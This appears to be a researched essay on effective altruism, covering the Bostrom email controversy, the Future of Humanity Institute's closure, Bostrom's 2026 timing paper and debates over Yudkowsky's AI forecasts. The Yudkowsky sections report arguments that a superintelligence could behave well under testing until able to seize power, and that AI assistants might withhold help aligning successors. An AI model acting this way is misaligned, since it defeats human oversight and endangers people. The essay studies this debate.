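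Banu thought the apology failed to take responsibility. Bostrom dwelt on how old the email was, how much rubbish other people had posted to the list and how his enemies might use it against him, which she called cowardly. She did not want to condemn people for a single old mistake, and she thought people should sometimes be able to say things that are plainly wrong. But she was troubled that someone who wrote about morality and the future of humanity showed so little awareness of where such ideas had led. American eugenics programmes had sterilised about 60,000 people, and defendants at Nuremberg had cited an American eugenicist.

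Cinera, who is Nigerian and lives in Britain, said that the affair had slightly raised his opinion of Bostrom. He found the email very distasteful but didn't think it useful to judge somebody by what he had written as a student and regretted almost at once. Above all, he was relieved that Bostrom hadn't pretended to hold more acceptable views. Cinera thought a movement would do less good if its leading thinkers felt pressure to pretend. A critic answered that Bostrom's honesty wasn't obviously worth it if it hurt Black members, encouraged racists and made it harder to raise money for malaria nets.

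Both could be right, since an apology can be honest and still be bad. One commenter was glad that Bostrom had not distorted his beliefs, but wanted to know what had changed in him since 1996, which the apology doesn't explain. Bostrom says in the apology that the email never represented his views, but in the email he said that he thought the sentence was true. A sympathetic reader suggested that the young Bostrom had enjoyed the clash between how repellent a sentence sounded and what it literally meant, as some philosophers enjoy paradoxes. That may well be the explanation, but Bostrom did not offer it.

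The passage on genetics caused the most trouble. One member took it as a dog whistle, a signal that racists would recognise and others might miss. Defenders thought that people should be free to say they don't know something, especially outside their own field. One of them added that treating people unfairly is wrong whatever studies find about the cause of a gap in test scores. This defender thought it dangerous to base the case against racism on the gap having no genetic component, because then a single surprising study could make racism acceptable.

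This is a good argument about ethics, but it doesn't fully excuse the passage. There is no good evidence that genes explain differences in average test scores between racial groups, and there is plenty of evidence that scores respond to circumstances. A commenter under the Centre for Effective Altruism's statement pointed to research in which adoption from a poor family into a rich one raised children's scores by 12 to 18 points, more than the remaining gap between Black and white Americans. Another commenter cited a survey in which 84% of intelligence researchers thought genes played some part in the gap. A member called Muireall replied that only 265 of the 1,345 people invited had responded, and no more than 102 had answered any of the questions with published results. Bostrom could have said, without claiming to be an expert, that the evidence did not support what he wrote in 1996.

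The debate itself added to the harm for some Black members and their friends. One commenter wrote that it hurt Black effective altruists when an influential philosopher said he was unsure about race and intelligence, and that this would make the movement less diverse. A man called Robert couldn't see how anyone could suspect racism in a movement that had spent hundreds of millions of dollars to improve lives, mostly in Africa. A newcomer, britomart, explained that people can send aid to Africa while believing that Africans are less intelligent. She had been relieved when the Centre said that racism was unwelcome. Robert's point shows that effective altruists aren't indifferent to the lives of Africans, but a Black student couldn't learn from it how other members would treat her at a meeting.

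Some members saw the affair as a conflict between two kinds of people. A psychology professor with Asperger's syndrome warned that if the movement punished every breach of social norms, it would drive away neurodivergent people, who often give offence without meaning to. An autistic member answered that discussions of race and IQ made him feel sick and anxious, and that Bostrom had obviously known he was breaking a taboo, since that was the subject of the email. A former researcher at Bostrom's institute saw a division between effective altruists close to the rationalist community, who wanted to debate the science or ignore the matter, and the rest, who wanted the movement to learn from it. This seems partly right, as Habryka's part in the argument suggests, but Cinera and Banu don't fit neatly into any such division.

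### Calls for him to step down

Some weeks later an anonymous member argued on the EA Forum that Bostrom should resign as director and remain at Oxford as a researcher. The member praised his scholarship, from the 2002 paper to *Superintelligence*, but thought he was a poor manager who had neglected relations with the university. Oxford's philosophy faculty had stopped the institute from hiring well before the apology, which worsened relations with the university, staff, funders and other organisations. A biosecurity researcher had already resigned, complaining of Bostrom's "careless attitude" to social justice and basic decency.

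Several people who had worked at the institute agreed that Bostrom should go, and some thought the institute could be saved only if he did. A colleague who had worked closely with him from 2011 to 2015 took no position, but wrote that nobody else could have created the place. In the colleague's view, universities constantly push researchers towards safe, conventional work, and Bostrom had resisted because he was "remarkably stubborn and difficult", which had also caused many of the later problems. The colleague suggested appointing a second director with real power. Others thought that Bostrom should stay for the time being, even if he was a bad manager, because members would otherwise conclude that an angry enough crowd could get anyone dismissed.

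The two sides were often answering different questions. Someone who thought the apology adequate could still want a new director, since the institute could not survive without the faculty's cooperation. The post's author weakened this practical argument by also calling the views in the apology disqualifying, which led many commenters to resume arguing about race and IQ.

### Oxford's inquiry and the end of the institute

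Oxford opened an investigation and condemned the views in the email while the investigation was under way. Bostrom later added an extract from the outcome, dated 10 August 2023, to his apology. The investigators told him, "we do not consider you to be a racist", and said they considered the apology sincere and were encouraged by how he had reflected on the matter since. The finding counters the accusation that he was secretly still a racist, but it couldn't settle whether the apology was good or whether he was the right person to run an institute.

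Eight months later, on 16 April 2024, the institute closed. In its closing statement, quoted in 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI ‘Existential Risk’ Research Shuts Down*, the institute blamed growing "administrative headwinds" within the philosophy faculty. The faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020, and in late 2023 it decided not to renew the remaining contracts. The freeze began more than two years before anyone outside the old mailing list discussed the email, so the email can't have caused it.

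Sandberg describes a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". His colleagues joked about a unit of work called the Oxford, equal to reading and writing 308 emails. That was how many it took to get one small grant into the institute's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. But he also accepts some of the blame, saying the institute didn't invest enough in university politics, several times badly misjudged how the rest of the university would take its messages, and kept an informal structure after it had grown too big for one. His account of the failures is gentler than the anonymous post's, but the two overlap a good deal.

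The closure of the Future of Humanity Institute saddened many members of the movement, whatever they thought of Bostrom, its director. The next day, Pablo (2024) shared Sandberg's report on the EA Forum in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, and readers gave the post 224 points. By then, people who had trained at the institute were working throughout AI safety and governance.

### Superintelligence for people now alive

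According to Bostrom's *Curriculum Vitae*, his Oxford professorship also ended in 2024. He has continued to write, and in early 2026 he returned to AI risk with a working paper that many readers took as an argument for hurrying AI development.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, starts from the fact that about 170,000 people die every day. Responding to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he argues that everyone will die within a few decades anyway if nobody builds superintelligence. He therefore compares building it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease, and rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette.

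The calculation counts only people who already exist. Bostrom assumes that they have 40 years left on average. A friendly superintelligence could develop treatments that keep everybody as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, whose chance of dying in any given year is about 0.07%. At that rate people would live for another 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400, years on average. If x is the probability that superintelligence kills everyone at once, then building it raises life expectancy whenever

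(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%.

The threshold depends on how long people would live afterwards and how good their lives would be. Bostrom's general rule gives these maximum risks:

| Remaining life expectancy if all goes well | Life no better than now | Life twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 33% | 67% |
| 1,400 years | 97% | 99% |

Even 20 extra years would justify a one-in-three risk of killing everybody, if average life expectancy were the only thing that mattered.

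Another option is to delay AI while researchers make it safer, though people would go on dying in the meantime. Someone with a life expectancy of 40 years has about a 2.5% chance of dying in each year of waiting. Suppose the risk from AI is 20%, and a year's research would reduce it to 18%. The chance of a safe launch would rise from 80% to 82%, a relative improvement of 2.5%, which would offset the chance of dying during that year. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, it is worth waiting about nine years, until the risk is close to 20%.

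This rough version reproduces the main pattern in Bostrom's results, where the best delay is usually a few years at most. The longest delays come when safety progress is neither very fast, which makes a long wait unnecessary, nor very slow, which makes it pointless. If the risk is extremely high and research hardly reduces it, the best choice is never to launch. For many of the cases he considers, Bostrom recommends developing the technology quickly and then pausing briefly before fully deploying it, though he warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

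### A change of mind or a change of question?

By the reasoning of Bostrom's earlier paper *Astronomical Waste*, cutting the risk from 20% to 18% would be worth a delay of more than 20 million years, but in his 2026 calculation it is barely worth a delay of one year. *Superintelligence* ends by calling the reduction of existential risk our principal moral priority, "at least from an impersonal and secular perspective", and some readers wondered why Bostrom had stopped arguing from that perspective.

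Bostrom hadn't renounced the impersonal view. In his preface to the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he explains that he had planned to analyse it too, but put this off because the text was already so long, and might never get to it. He also warns that working out the best timing overall would require considering other important factors. In the comments, he said he wouldn't argue that counting only existing people was the correct approach, though it might deserve some weight in a more complicated ethical view. He also didn't mean that a 97% risk was acceptable. The simple model shows only that life expectancy would rise, and his later models allow for other considerations, such as the possibility that a person's thousandth year is worth less than their fiftieth.

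Bostrom had also written about the subject before. He considered the interests of existing people in *Astronomical Waste*, and in 2005 he published a fable attacking our resignation to ageing, in which a dragon eats thousands of people a day while everyone else learns to accept it.

But the 97% figure depends on treating 1,400 years of life as 35 times as good as 40. Someone who thought such a long life only twice as good as an ordinary one would accept a risk of at most 50%. The figure also leaves out most of what people would lose besides their own years, such as their hopes for their children and for the world after them. Bostrom discusses some of these hopes later in the paper and accepts that concern for one's children tends to favour waiting longer.

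The reviews from people worried about AI were mostly hostile. Zvi Mowshowitz discussed the paper under the heading "A Very Bad Paper" in *AI #156 Part 2*, a February 2026 edition of his newsletter. A critic on LessWrong said that Bostrom had mainly supplied excuses for the few people who would kill 97% of humanity to prolong the lives of the other 3%. This misdescribes the model, in which everyone faces the same gamble and either all die or all live. But the critic had a point about consent, because a handful of companies would be taking the gamble for eight billion people, many of whom would refuse it.

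Another reader complained that Bostrom should have stated his most important assumption more prominently. Bostrom asked whether it could be more prominent than in the title, which ends with the words "Mundane Considerations for Existing People". One of the paper's supporters thought Bostrom had broken a taboo on LessWrong by pointing out that a pause could deprive billions of living people of the benefits of faster medical progress, and wanted him to go further.

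Bostrom thanks Ord, Cotton-Barratt, Sandberg and Max Dalton, a former head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, for their comments on the paper. They may not agree with it, but he is still in touch with people he worked with in Oxford. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who counts Bostrom among his greatest influences, still finds things to admire in him but calls the case for speeding up AI abhorrent in present circumstances. Häggström is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65.

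## How is Eliezer Yudkowsky regarded in the movement?

Effective altruists widely credit Eliezer Yudkowsky with seeing the danger from AI years before almost anyone else, but many who now work on it think he is far too sure of his conclusions. He thinks superintelligence will almost certainly kill everyone unless governments stop companies from building it. MacAskill and Garfinkel, who both take the danger seriously, have put the risk at 10% or less, and some effective altruists work for the companies Yudkowsky wants to stop. As with Bostrom, the evidence comes mostly from posts, comments and reviews, which show why members disagree with him but not how many do.

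### From building AI to stopping it

When Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, he was trying to build a superintelligence. He was worried about nanotechnology, meaning machines that assemble things atom by atom, and hoped that a friendly superintelligence would arrive first and keep it under control. He later came to believe that a superintelligence would be deadly unless somebody worked out how to give it the right goals, and the institute, now called MIRI, turned to that problem.

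Transformer's *Book Review* of Yudkowsky's latest book compares him to a figure from Greek tragedy, because his warnings about how powerful AI could become also attracted people to AI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that Yudkowsky got many people interested in human-level AI, helped DeepMind get funding and was critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, four years after Karnofsky declined to recommend it, but expressed strong reservations about MIRI's research. In 2017 it gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, after an outside machine-learning researcher reviewed some of MIRI's work very favourably. Both grants were far smaller than the £13.3 million that Bostrom's institute received in 2018.

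Yudkowsky became steadily more pessimistic. Kraus (2025) recounts in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that Yudkowsky announced MIRI's new strategy, "death with dignity", on 1 April 2022. The announcement looked like an April Fool's joke, but he was serious about its main point, which was that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard, so the most anyone could do was improve hopeless odds a little.

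### What members credit to him

Even members who argue against Yudkowsky usually begin by acknowledging how much he has contributed to the field. Garfinkel names him and Bostrom as the two people most responsible for developing and popularising concern about AI. The EA Forum post *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* expresses disappointment with his 2025 book but calls him the founder of AI safety.

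Members have also taken ideas about giving from him. In his 2009 essay "Purchase Fuzzies and Utilons Separately", he advises people to separate the donations that make them feel good from the ones meant to do the most good. Someone who wants a warm glow can hold a door open for a stranger, then donate money wherever it achieves the most. The EA Forum's page on Yudkowsky lists the essay, with 121 points, and a Portuguese translation by the Brazilian effective altruism group.

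Some admirers go further and suggest that effective altruists might hardly know about overcoming bias or Bayesian reasoning (adjusting beliefs in proportion to the evidence) if Yudkowsky hadn't written about them. Garfinkel doubts this. He learned about Bayes' theorem, cognitive biases, expected utility and population ethics from university courses and popular books such as *Thinking, Fast and Slow* before he came across either community. Two other members, Carl Shulman and John Halstead, have made similar points about themselves. Garfinkel admits that he was lucky in his courses and that an earlier student, or one with a different major, would have found this harder. The experiences of three well-read people show that Yudkowsky wasn't the only source of these ideas, but not how most members learned them.

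### The case against deferring to him

Garfinkel thought the reaction to Yudkowsky's essay "death with dignity" was a bad sign. The essay contained hardly any new arguments, yet it frightened many people, and he concluded that they were reacting simply to the fact that Yudkowsky believed what it said. He worried that newcomers in particular would become anxious, neglect other risks and make the movement look like a cult. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel 2022) argues that people should not defer to Yudkowsky's estimates more than to those of any other clever person who has thought about AI risk for a long time. At the time, Garfinkel put the risk of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage, which he called extremely high.

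Garfinkel's evidence was a list of Yudkowsky's old forecasts. Until at least 1999, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to arrive suddenly, no later than 2010, and to wipe out humanity by default. He was about 20 at the time, and a commenter compared the example to a bad school essay. Garfinkel replied that people who write bad school essays don't usually found organisations based on them and devote years to the work. He also thought the old forecast was strikingly similar to Yudkowsky's current one, because in both Yudkowsky predicts that a new technology will almost certainly kill everyone soon.

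In 2001 Yudkowsky expected his own small team to build an AI that surpassed humans sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. The institute began work on a new programming language for this, called Flare, which according to its documentation would solve problems that no other language realistically could. Garfinkel, who had only skimmed the technical work, knew of no promising later research that built on it.

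These two forecasts were plainly wrong. A more recent example is harder to score. In 2008 Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson about how advanced AI would arrive. Yudkowsky pictured a small team in a basement using a few deep insights to write a program clever enough to improve itself, which would then rapidly outgrow everyone else. Hanson thought progress would depend more on computing power and on "content", roughly what people now call data.

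Yudkowsky's reasons included that it takes little information to specify a person. A human genome fits into less than a gigabyte, and a small difference in design seems to separate us from chimpanzees, who have no science. Garfinkel replied that even if about ten million lines of code were enough for a program with human abilities, a lack of computing power could still hold developers back. He found the arguments much too weak for such an extreme prediction. When Hanson suggested that Yudkowsky was forecasting growth of twenty orders of magnitude in a week, Yudkowsky said this sounded wrong except for the last stage, after the AI had nanotechnology. He expected several years of work before the AI reached the critical point.

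Hanson was closer than Yudkowsky on what progress would require, since today's AI systems need enormous amounts of computing power and data, and thousands of people build them. But neither man foresaw deep learning, and Hanson had praised Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, which now looks like a dead end.

Garfinkel's remaining examples depend on whether the reader accepts his criticism of the arguments. Yudkowsky recalls putting the chance of doom at around 50% in the early 2010s. Garfinkel thought the case published by then had gaps too large to support that figure. He also thought Yudkowsky had relied too heavily on coherence arguments, which start from the fact that inconsistent preferences can leave an agent worse off. An agent that pays $1 to swap vanilla ice cream for strawberry, $1 to swap strawberry for chocolate and $1 to swap chocolate for vanilla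 ends up with vanilla again and $3 poorer. According to these arguments, a capable AI should therefore remove such inconsistencies, and it will then act as if it were maximising some fixed measure of value. The usual objection is that any behaviour maximises something, since the agent might have valued exactly that series of swaps. The mathematics therefore doesn't show that AI systems will seek power without some further assumption about what they will want.

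Garfinkel acknowledged that he had cherry-picked these examples and that a fuller survey would make Yudkowsky look better. He thought there was about a 50% chance he would have to correct something. After a long discussion in the comments, he wrote that he had not adequately supported his central claim about how much to defer, because he had never properly weighed the failed forecasts against Yudkowsky's long experience and early insight. He said he would have qualified or dropped the example about coherence. But he still thought Yudkowsky had a substantial bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions.

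That more modest conclusion seems right. A biased sample can't establish how often someone is wrong, but it can show that he has been very confident and very wrong more than once on questions much like this one.

### Originality or calibration?

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, downvoted Garfinkel's post, though he agreed that people gave Yudkowsky's views too much weight. He considered Yudkowsky one of the best few thinkers in the world on a very difficult subject. Judging thinkers by their misses favours people who make no large claims, because they never build up a mixed record. Ngo thought that deference was mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, and that the movement's shift towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade was better evidence about him than anything on Garfinkel's list.

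Garfinkel replied that an unusually original thinker may not be unusually good at estimating probabilities. He said most of the community already took AI risk seriously and needed to know whether the chance of everyone dying soon was 5% or 99%. He later added that pioneers may be attached to their theories, and that people can be early to an idea because they are too confident before the evidence arrives.

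Rohin Shah, who worked on AI safety at DeepMind, sided with Garfinkel and gave examples of how much the number can matter. If AI is 99.99% likely to kill everyone, work to stop pandemics from causing extinction keeps only a ten-thousandth of its value, because humanity would almost certainly not survive to benefit, whereas at 50% it keeps half. Ngo replied that nobody should adopt one of Yudkowsky's estimates without the others. Yudkowsky also thinks that most money spent on AI safety achieves very little, so his pessimism is a poor reason to move funds there from biosecurity.

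Ngo proposed correcting for the overconfidence and then listening to what was left. Suppose an organisation is valuable only if a few of Yudkowsky's key claims are true. Yudkowsky gives them 90% and Ngo gives them 10%. Cut Yudkowsky's figure in half, give it 30% of the weight, and give the rest to Ngo's:

0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10% = 20.5%.

The organisation then looks about twice as valuable as on Ngo's view alone, whereas full deference to Yudkowsky would make it look nine times as valuable.

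This is a sensible method, but anyone who halves Yudkowsky's probabilities before using them has stopped treating him as an authority on probabilities, which is most of what Garfinkel wanted. Ngo's point about originality is a good reason to read Yudkowsky. A student choosing what to study may get more from him than from a cautious forecaster, but a donor dividing money between AI and pandemics needs the forecaster more.

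### Where Christiano agreed and disagreed

Ngo and Garfinkel both recommended a different assessment, which Paul Christiano published on the same day as Garfinkel's post. Christiano listed his agreements and disagreements with "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", in which Yudkowsky explained why he expected everyone to die.

Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that powerful AI systems could well disempower humanity deliberately and permanently. He also agreed that people might not reach a consensus about the danger until it was serious, that the world might respond badly even then, and that many projects described as alignment research avoided the hard parts of the problem. Ngo thought many other researchers would accept these points, and that Yudkowsky deserved a lot of credit for them.

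The disagreements were mostly about how much people could learn before it was too late. Yudkowsky stresses that the first attempt to align a system capable of taking over must succeed. Christiano accepted this, but thought researchers could still learn from experiments and failures with weaker systems. He also doubted that one AI would suddenly be able to defeat everyone with nanotechnology, because he expected slightly less capable systems to have already transformed research or caused more ordinary disasters. In general, he thought Yudkowsky raised many good considerations but drew far stronger conclusions than they supported.

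Christiano's criticism is the more useful one because it addresses Yudkowsky's reasons for his forecast rather than his past. Christiano had also spent years on the problem and was seriously worried himself.

### "Frequently, confidently, egregiously wrong"

In August 2023, a philosophy blogger and former admirer of Yudkowsky known as Omnizoid, or Bentham's Bulldog, published a much harsher attack on the Forum, titled "Eliezer Yudkowsky Is Frequently, Confidently, Egregiously Wrong". Omnizoid wrote that Yudkowsky sounded convincing on unfamiliar subjects but unreasonable on nearly every one that Omnizoid knew something about, and gave consciousness, decision theory and animal minds as examples. The post was less well received than Garfinkel's, with 44 points against 285, though it drew 204 comments.

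The example about consciousness concerns philosophical zombies, beings physically identical to people but without experiences. Some philosophers argue that if such beings are even possible, consciousness must be something beyond the physical world. Yudkowsky had written that the standard name for this position was epiphenomenalism, the view that consciousness has no effect on anything. He had then attacked epiphenomenalism, arguing that it would be an astonishing coincidence if we talked so accurately about our experiences when they had no influence on what we said.

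Omnizoid objected that this was the wrong target, because a person can believe that consciousness moves our bodies and still imagine a world in which some other law moves them in exactly the same way and nobody feels anything. David Chalmers, the best-known defender of the zombie argument, had told Yudkowsky years before that he accepted the possibility of zombies but did not endorse epiphenomenalism.

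Yudkowsky replied under the post that he had never thought philosophers openly drew this conclusion. He thought they were confused about what they had imagined. A zombie's body contains all the physical causes of its behaviour, including its remarks about consciousness, so whatever the zombie lacks can't be what makes us talk about consciousness. He also complained that Omnizoid had made personal attacks before giving any arguments, and declined to answer the rest.

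A commenter with a doctorate in the philosophy of consciousness thought Yudkowsky had made a mistake, but a subtle one. Some philosophers think that, given further assumptions, anyone who accepts that zombies are possible must also accept epiphenomenalism. Yudkowsky misdescribed his opponents' position, which is a real fault in someone so dismissive of philosophers. But he had a respectable argument about where that position leads, so "egregiously" is too strong a word for his error.

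The dispute about animals matters more to effective altruists, because animal welfare is one of the movement's main causes. Yudkowsky has argued that pigs almost certainly have no conscious experiences, because he thinks consciousness requires a mind that can reflect on itself. Supporters of animal welfare could hardly accept this, and most scientists who have expressed a view think that all mammals are conscious. One commenter blamed Yudkowsky for the rationalists' lack of interest in animal welfare, while another doubted that a few Facebook posts had so much influence.

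### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that if anybody builds a superintelligence with anything like today's methods, everyone on Earth will die. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) are often told that their work on automation will destroy the world. They had found no standard version of the argument to respond to, and thought the book came closest to providing one.

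According to the argument, developers train an AI system until it performs well rather than writing down its goals, which leaves it with a jumble of drives that happened to produce good results in training. Evolution similarly selected our ancestors for having children, but their descendants invented contraception. A weak system's drives may look close enough to what people wanted, but a superintelligence would have many more options for satisfying its drives, and would do so in ways that probably leave no room for people.

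On this view, testing wouldn't help either, because a test on a system that can't take over won't reliably show what it will do once it can. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Rob Bensinger of MIRI, illustrates this with a ruler who feels safe because he gives his general only one new soldier a day. However slowly the army grows, it eventually becomes large enough for a coup, and the general's good behaviour until then is little evidence of what he will do next.

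MacAskill's review on Twitter got more than a hundred thousand views. He said he had hoped for the strongest version of the case and was disappointed that the arguments were worse than he expected. He argued that developers have many tools that evolution lacked, and that current systems are imperfectly aligned but not catastrophically misaligned. He also argued that an AI that disliked risk might prefer a safe deal with humans to a risky attempt to conquer them. Above all, he thought Yudkowsky and Soares had skipped the crucial period when AI systems are about as capable as people. In that period, he thought, researchers could use those systems to help align slightly better ones, then use the better ones to help align their successors.

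Bensinger answered that an AI's dislike of risk protects people only while taking over is the risky choice, and that taking control can be the safer choice, as it can in a group project. He also expected little from AI assistants. They might be as stumped as people are, confidently lead researchers in the wrong direction, or visibly make no progress. Any that were clever enough to solve the problem might also realize that helping was against their interests.

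These replies make MacAskill's hopes look uncertain, but near-certain doom requires all of them to fail. MacAskill asked how anyone could be so sure that all the work people might do, with AI assistance and perhaps extra time, would not be enough. Bensinger's answers make a good case that the risk is large, but they come nowhere near justifying an estimate of 99%.

Clara Collier, who reviewed the book for the magazine Asterisk in *More Was Possible*, objected on similar grounds and found it less coherent than its authors' earlier writing. Max Harms of MIRI replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, and Collier commented there that she would have agreed with a book that claimed "an Unacceptably High Chance We Might All Die".

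Other reviewers liked the book despite sharing this doubt. Zvi Mowshowitz, who also praised it highly, collected many of their reactions in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, called the first two parts the best available explanation of the basic risk for a general audience, but would tell readers to skip the third part, on what to do about it. The forecaster Peter Wildeford thought the book was overconfident and very depressing, but also "a much-needed missing piece". Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, agreed with about 90% of it.

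Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism was grateful to Yudkowsky and Soares for bringing AI safety to a wide audience, but thought it unhelpful to present doom as a foregone conclusion. He cited a 2022 study in which superforecasters and AI researchers put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at between about 0.4% and 3%. Mowshowitz replied that the book's prediction is conditional, since its title begins with "If", and thought Robinson was mainly protecting the movement's respectability. Mowshowitz is right that the prediction is conditional, but Robinson's forecasters would still strongly disagree with it unless they thought superintelligence itself was very unlikely this century.

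Several critics complained that Yudkowsky had said much the same thing for twenty years and had not learned from modern AI. Bensinger pointed to one argument that had changed. The new book says little about Yudkowsky's old point that value is fragile, because modern AI has made him more pessimistic. He now thinks current methods are too crude to produce an AI that shares almost all human values and misses only one.

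### How his forecasts look now

AI has improved so quickly since 2022 that some of Yudkowsky's views look better than they did when Garfinkel wrote. Christiano lost a bet to him on how soon AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano had said beforehand that losing might raise his probability of a very sudden jump in AI abilities to 50%, from the 30% he had given in 2018. But both men had expected AI not to win gold by 2025. Christiano had given it about an 8% chance and Yudkowsky at least 16%, so the result should shift a neutral observer's odds towards Yudkowsky by a factor of only about two.

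Another idea that Yudkowsky used to argue for, that AI would pass from the level of a village idiot to that of Einstein almost at once, has fared worse. His reason was that the distance between the two is tiny on the scale of all possible minds. Jeffrey Ladish, who works on AI risk and defended the book against Collier, thinks this was quite wrong. AI systems have spent years in that range, and researchers may be able to use them for safety work. Mowshowitz agrees that those years are a major source of hope, but thinks the idea was still more right than wrong, since AI will probably spend years rather than decades there.

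A participant in another online discussion reread an old debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano about the speed of AI progress, and judged that Christiano looked slightly better. Christiano had expected AI to attract more investment and earn more money before it matched humans, and its coding ability to improve more smoothly. The participant wanted someone to grade all of the old predictions made by MIRI and its critics. That would be a much better test than Garfinkel's list, but it wouldn't settle the most important forecast, because that forecast is about a kind of system nobody has built yet.

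### A halt, or a safety job at an AI company

In March 2023 Yudkowsky wrote in Time magazine that a pause in AI development would not be enough. He wanted governments to stop all large training runs indefinitely and to be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the ban. Readers of the EA Forum gave the article 211 points, though they may only have thought it worth reading. The next day titotal posted a reply titled "Nuclear brinksmanship is not a good AI x-risk strategy".

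The book repeats the call for a halt. It asks governments to sign international treaties, gather AI chips where they can monitor them, and ban research that could lead to superintelligence. Readers who aren't fully convinced should at least want governments to build the ability to stop later, according to a summary in the discussion of *Contra Collier on IABIED*.

MacAskill thinks a halt is very unlikely and could backfire. If the leading companies stopped and the others caught up, more competitors would be racing when development resumed. He prefers to try many partial measures at once, including technical research, regulation and ways to slow AI down at the most dangerous stage. He would also like governments to be able to slow development later. For now, though, he leans towards thinking faster progress is mildly good. If AI systems start to improve themselves while computing power is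 still scarce, they will improve more slowly, and society will have longer to react. He holds this view loosely and says he often changes his mind.

The same disagreement explains why some effective altruists take jobs at AI companies. Carlsmith went to Anthropic despite his worries, and Robinson is one of the trustees who help oversee it. Such work can still be useful when the risk is high. If the danger is 90% and a safety team can cut it by a hundredth of its size, the team removes 0.9 percentage points, compared with 0.1 if the danger were 10%. Yudkowsky objects that the work hardly reduces the danger at all, while the company that pays for it helps drive the AI race.

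Some of his colleagues therefore see the movement's links with Anthropic as a serious fault. Bensinger thinks effective altruism has probably reduced AI risk overall, though he is very unsure. When asked what harm the movement had done, he pointed to Anthropic, and especially to Open Philanthropy's entanglement with the company.

The two sides also disagree about tactics. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* describes people who want gradual measures and try to stay on good terms with universities, companies and governments by sounding moderate. MIRI thinks the public is tired of carefully managed messages and might act if someone stated the danger plainly. MacAskill has seen plain statements backfire. In 2024 he tried to persuade a potential donor, who could have doubled the world's philanthropic spending on AI safety, to start funding it. The donor took the danger very seriously but assumed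 that "AI safety" meant stopping AI development, and was annoyed to keep hearing an idea that seemed so foolish. MacAskill suspected that Yudkowsky's article in Time was largely to blame.

MacAskill's position is closer to MIRI's than Bensinger first thought. Bensinger had accused him of more or less asking governments to let the race happen, and apologised after Shlegeris and others said this was wrong. Bensinger then listed the views that mattered most to MIRI: that the companies are wildly irresponsible, that governments should monitor computing power, and that the world might need to slow down or stop. He cared much less whether someone put the risk at 20% to 50% or higher. Shlegeris agreed that such views mattered more for deciding what to do than the claim that doom is nearly certain. But he said Yudkowsky and Soares had chosen to build their book around that claim, so reviewers were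 entitled to judge them on it.

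## What would make someone central to a movement without a leader?

Effective altruism has no leader and no list of members, so calling someone central to it could mean that they founded it, supplied ideas it relies on, held office or controlled its money, brought in members, earned members' trust, or simply identified as an effective altruist. William MacAskill and Peter Singer are central by some of these tests but not others. Yudkowsky's website LessWrong was the most common route into the movement in 2014 but is now a minor one, and Bostrom isn't among the authors whom members most often name as their introduction to it.

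### Founders, thinkers and funders

MacAskill has the best claim to be a founder. He helped to start Giving What We Can, 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism, and interviewers still introduce him as the movement's cofounder, as Mounk does in *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism*. Singer has a weaker claim. He calls EA "the movement I helped to launch" in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* (2026), but says that a group of Oxford students founded it, partly inspired by his example of the drowning child. He later founded The Life You Can Save, a charity that has raised more than $140 million for other charities.

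Singer seems much more central when judged by his ideas. One way to judge an idea's importance is to imagine the movement without it. Without Singer's argument that distance doesn't weaken our duty to help, Toby Ord might never have thought of starting Giving What We Can. Without Bostrom's concept of existential risk, GiveWell would probably look much as it does today, but the people who worry about extinction would lack the idea that organises their work. So a thinker can be indispensable to one part of the movement and nearly irrelevant to another.

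Control of money is a separate criterion. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz control more of EA's money than anyone else, though few people would call either of them one of its thinkers. MacAskill is now a research fellow at Forethought, which gives him no formal control over Tuna and Moskovitz's budget. Zachary Robinson runs the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement but doesn't direct it. Bostrom and Yudkowsky each built an institute that received money from the movement rather than supplying it.

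None of this guarantees trust. The philosopher Émile Torres, a fierce critic of the movement, writes in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (Torres, 2026) that MacAskill had lunch with Sam Bankman-Fried in 2012 and became his moral adviser. After FTX collapsed, a member could hold that connection against MacAskill without doubting that he was a founder. Similarly, many members who think everyone should read Yudkowsky wouldn't rely on his estimate of the risk.

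### How members arrived

Since 2014, the EA Survey has asked people how they first heard of effective altruism. That year 39% of respondents said LessWrong, the most common answer. By 2019 LessWrong had fallen to 9.6%, level with 80,000 Hours and behind personal contacts at 14%, according to Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019*. It was still below 10% in 2024, when personal contacts were at 18% and 80,000 Hours at 16%.

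The 2014 figure may exaggerate how important LessWrong was. It comes from a sample of 813 self-described effective altruists, and the survey's organisers warned that the sample might not represent the whole movement. If LessWrong readers were more likely to see the questionnaire, they would be over-represented. But even if the true share was half as large, Yudkowsky's site would still have brought in a lot of people.

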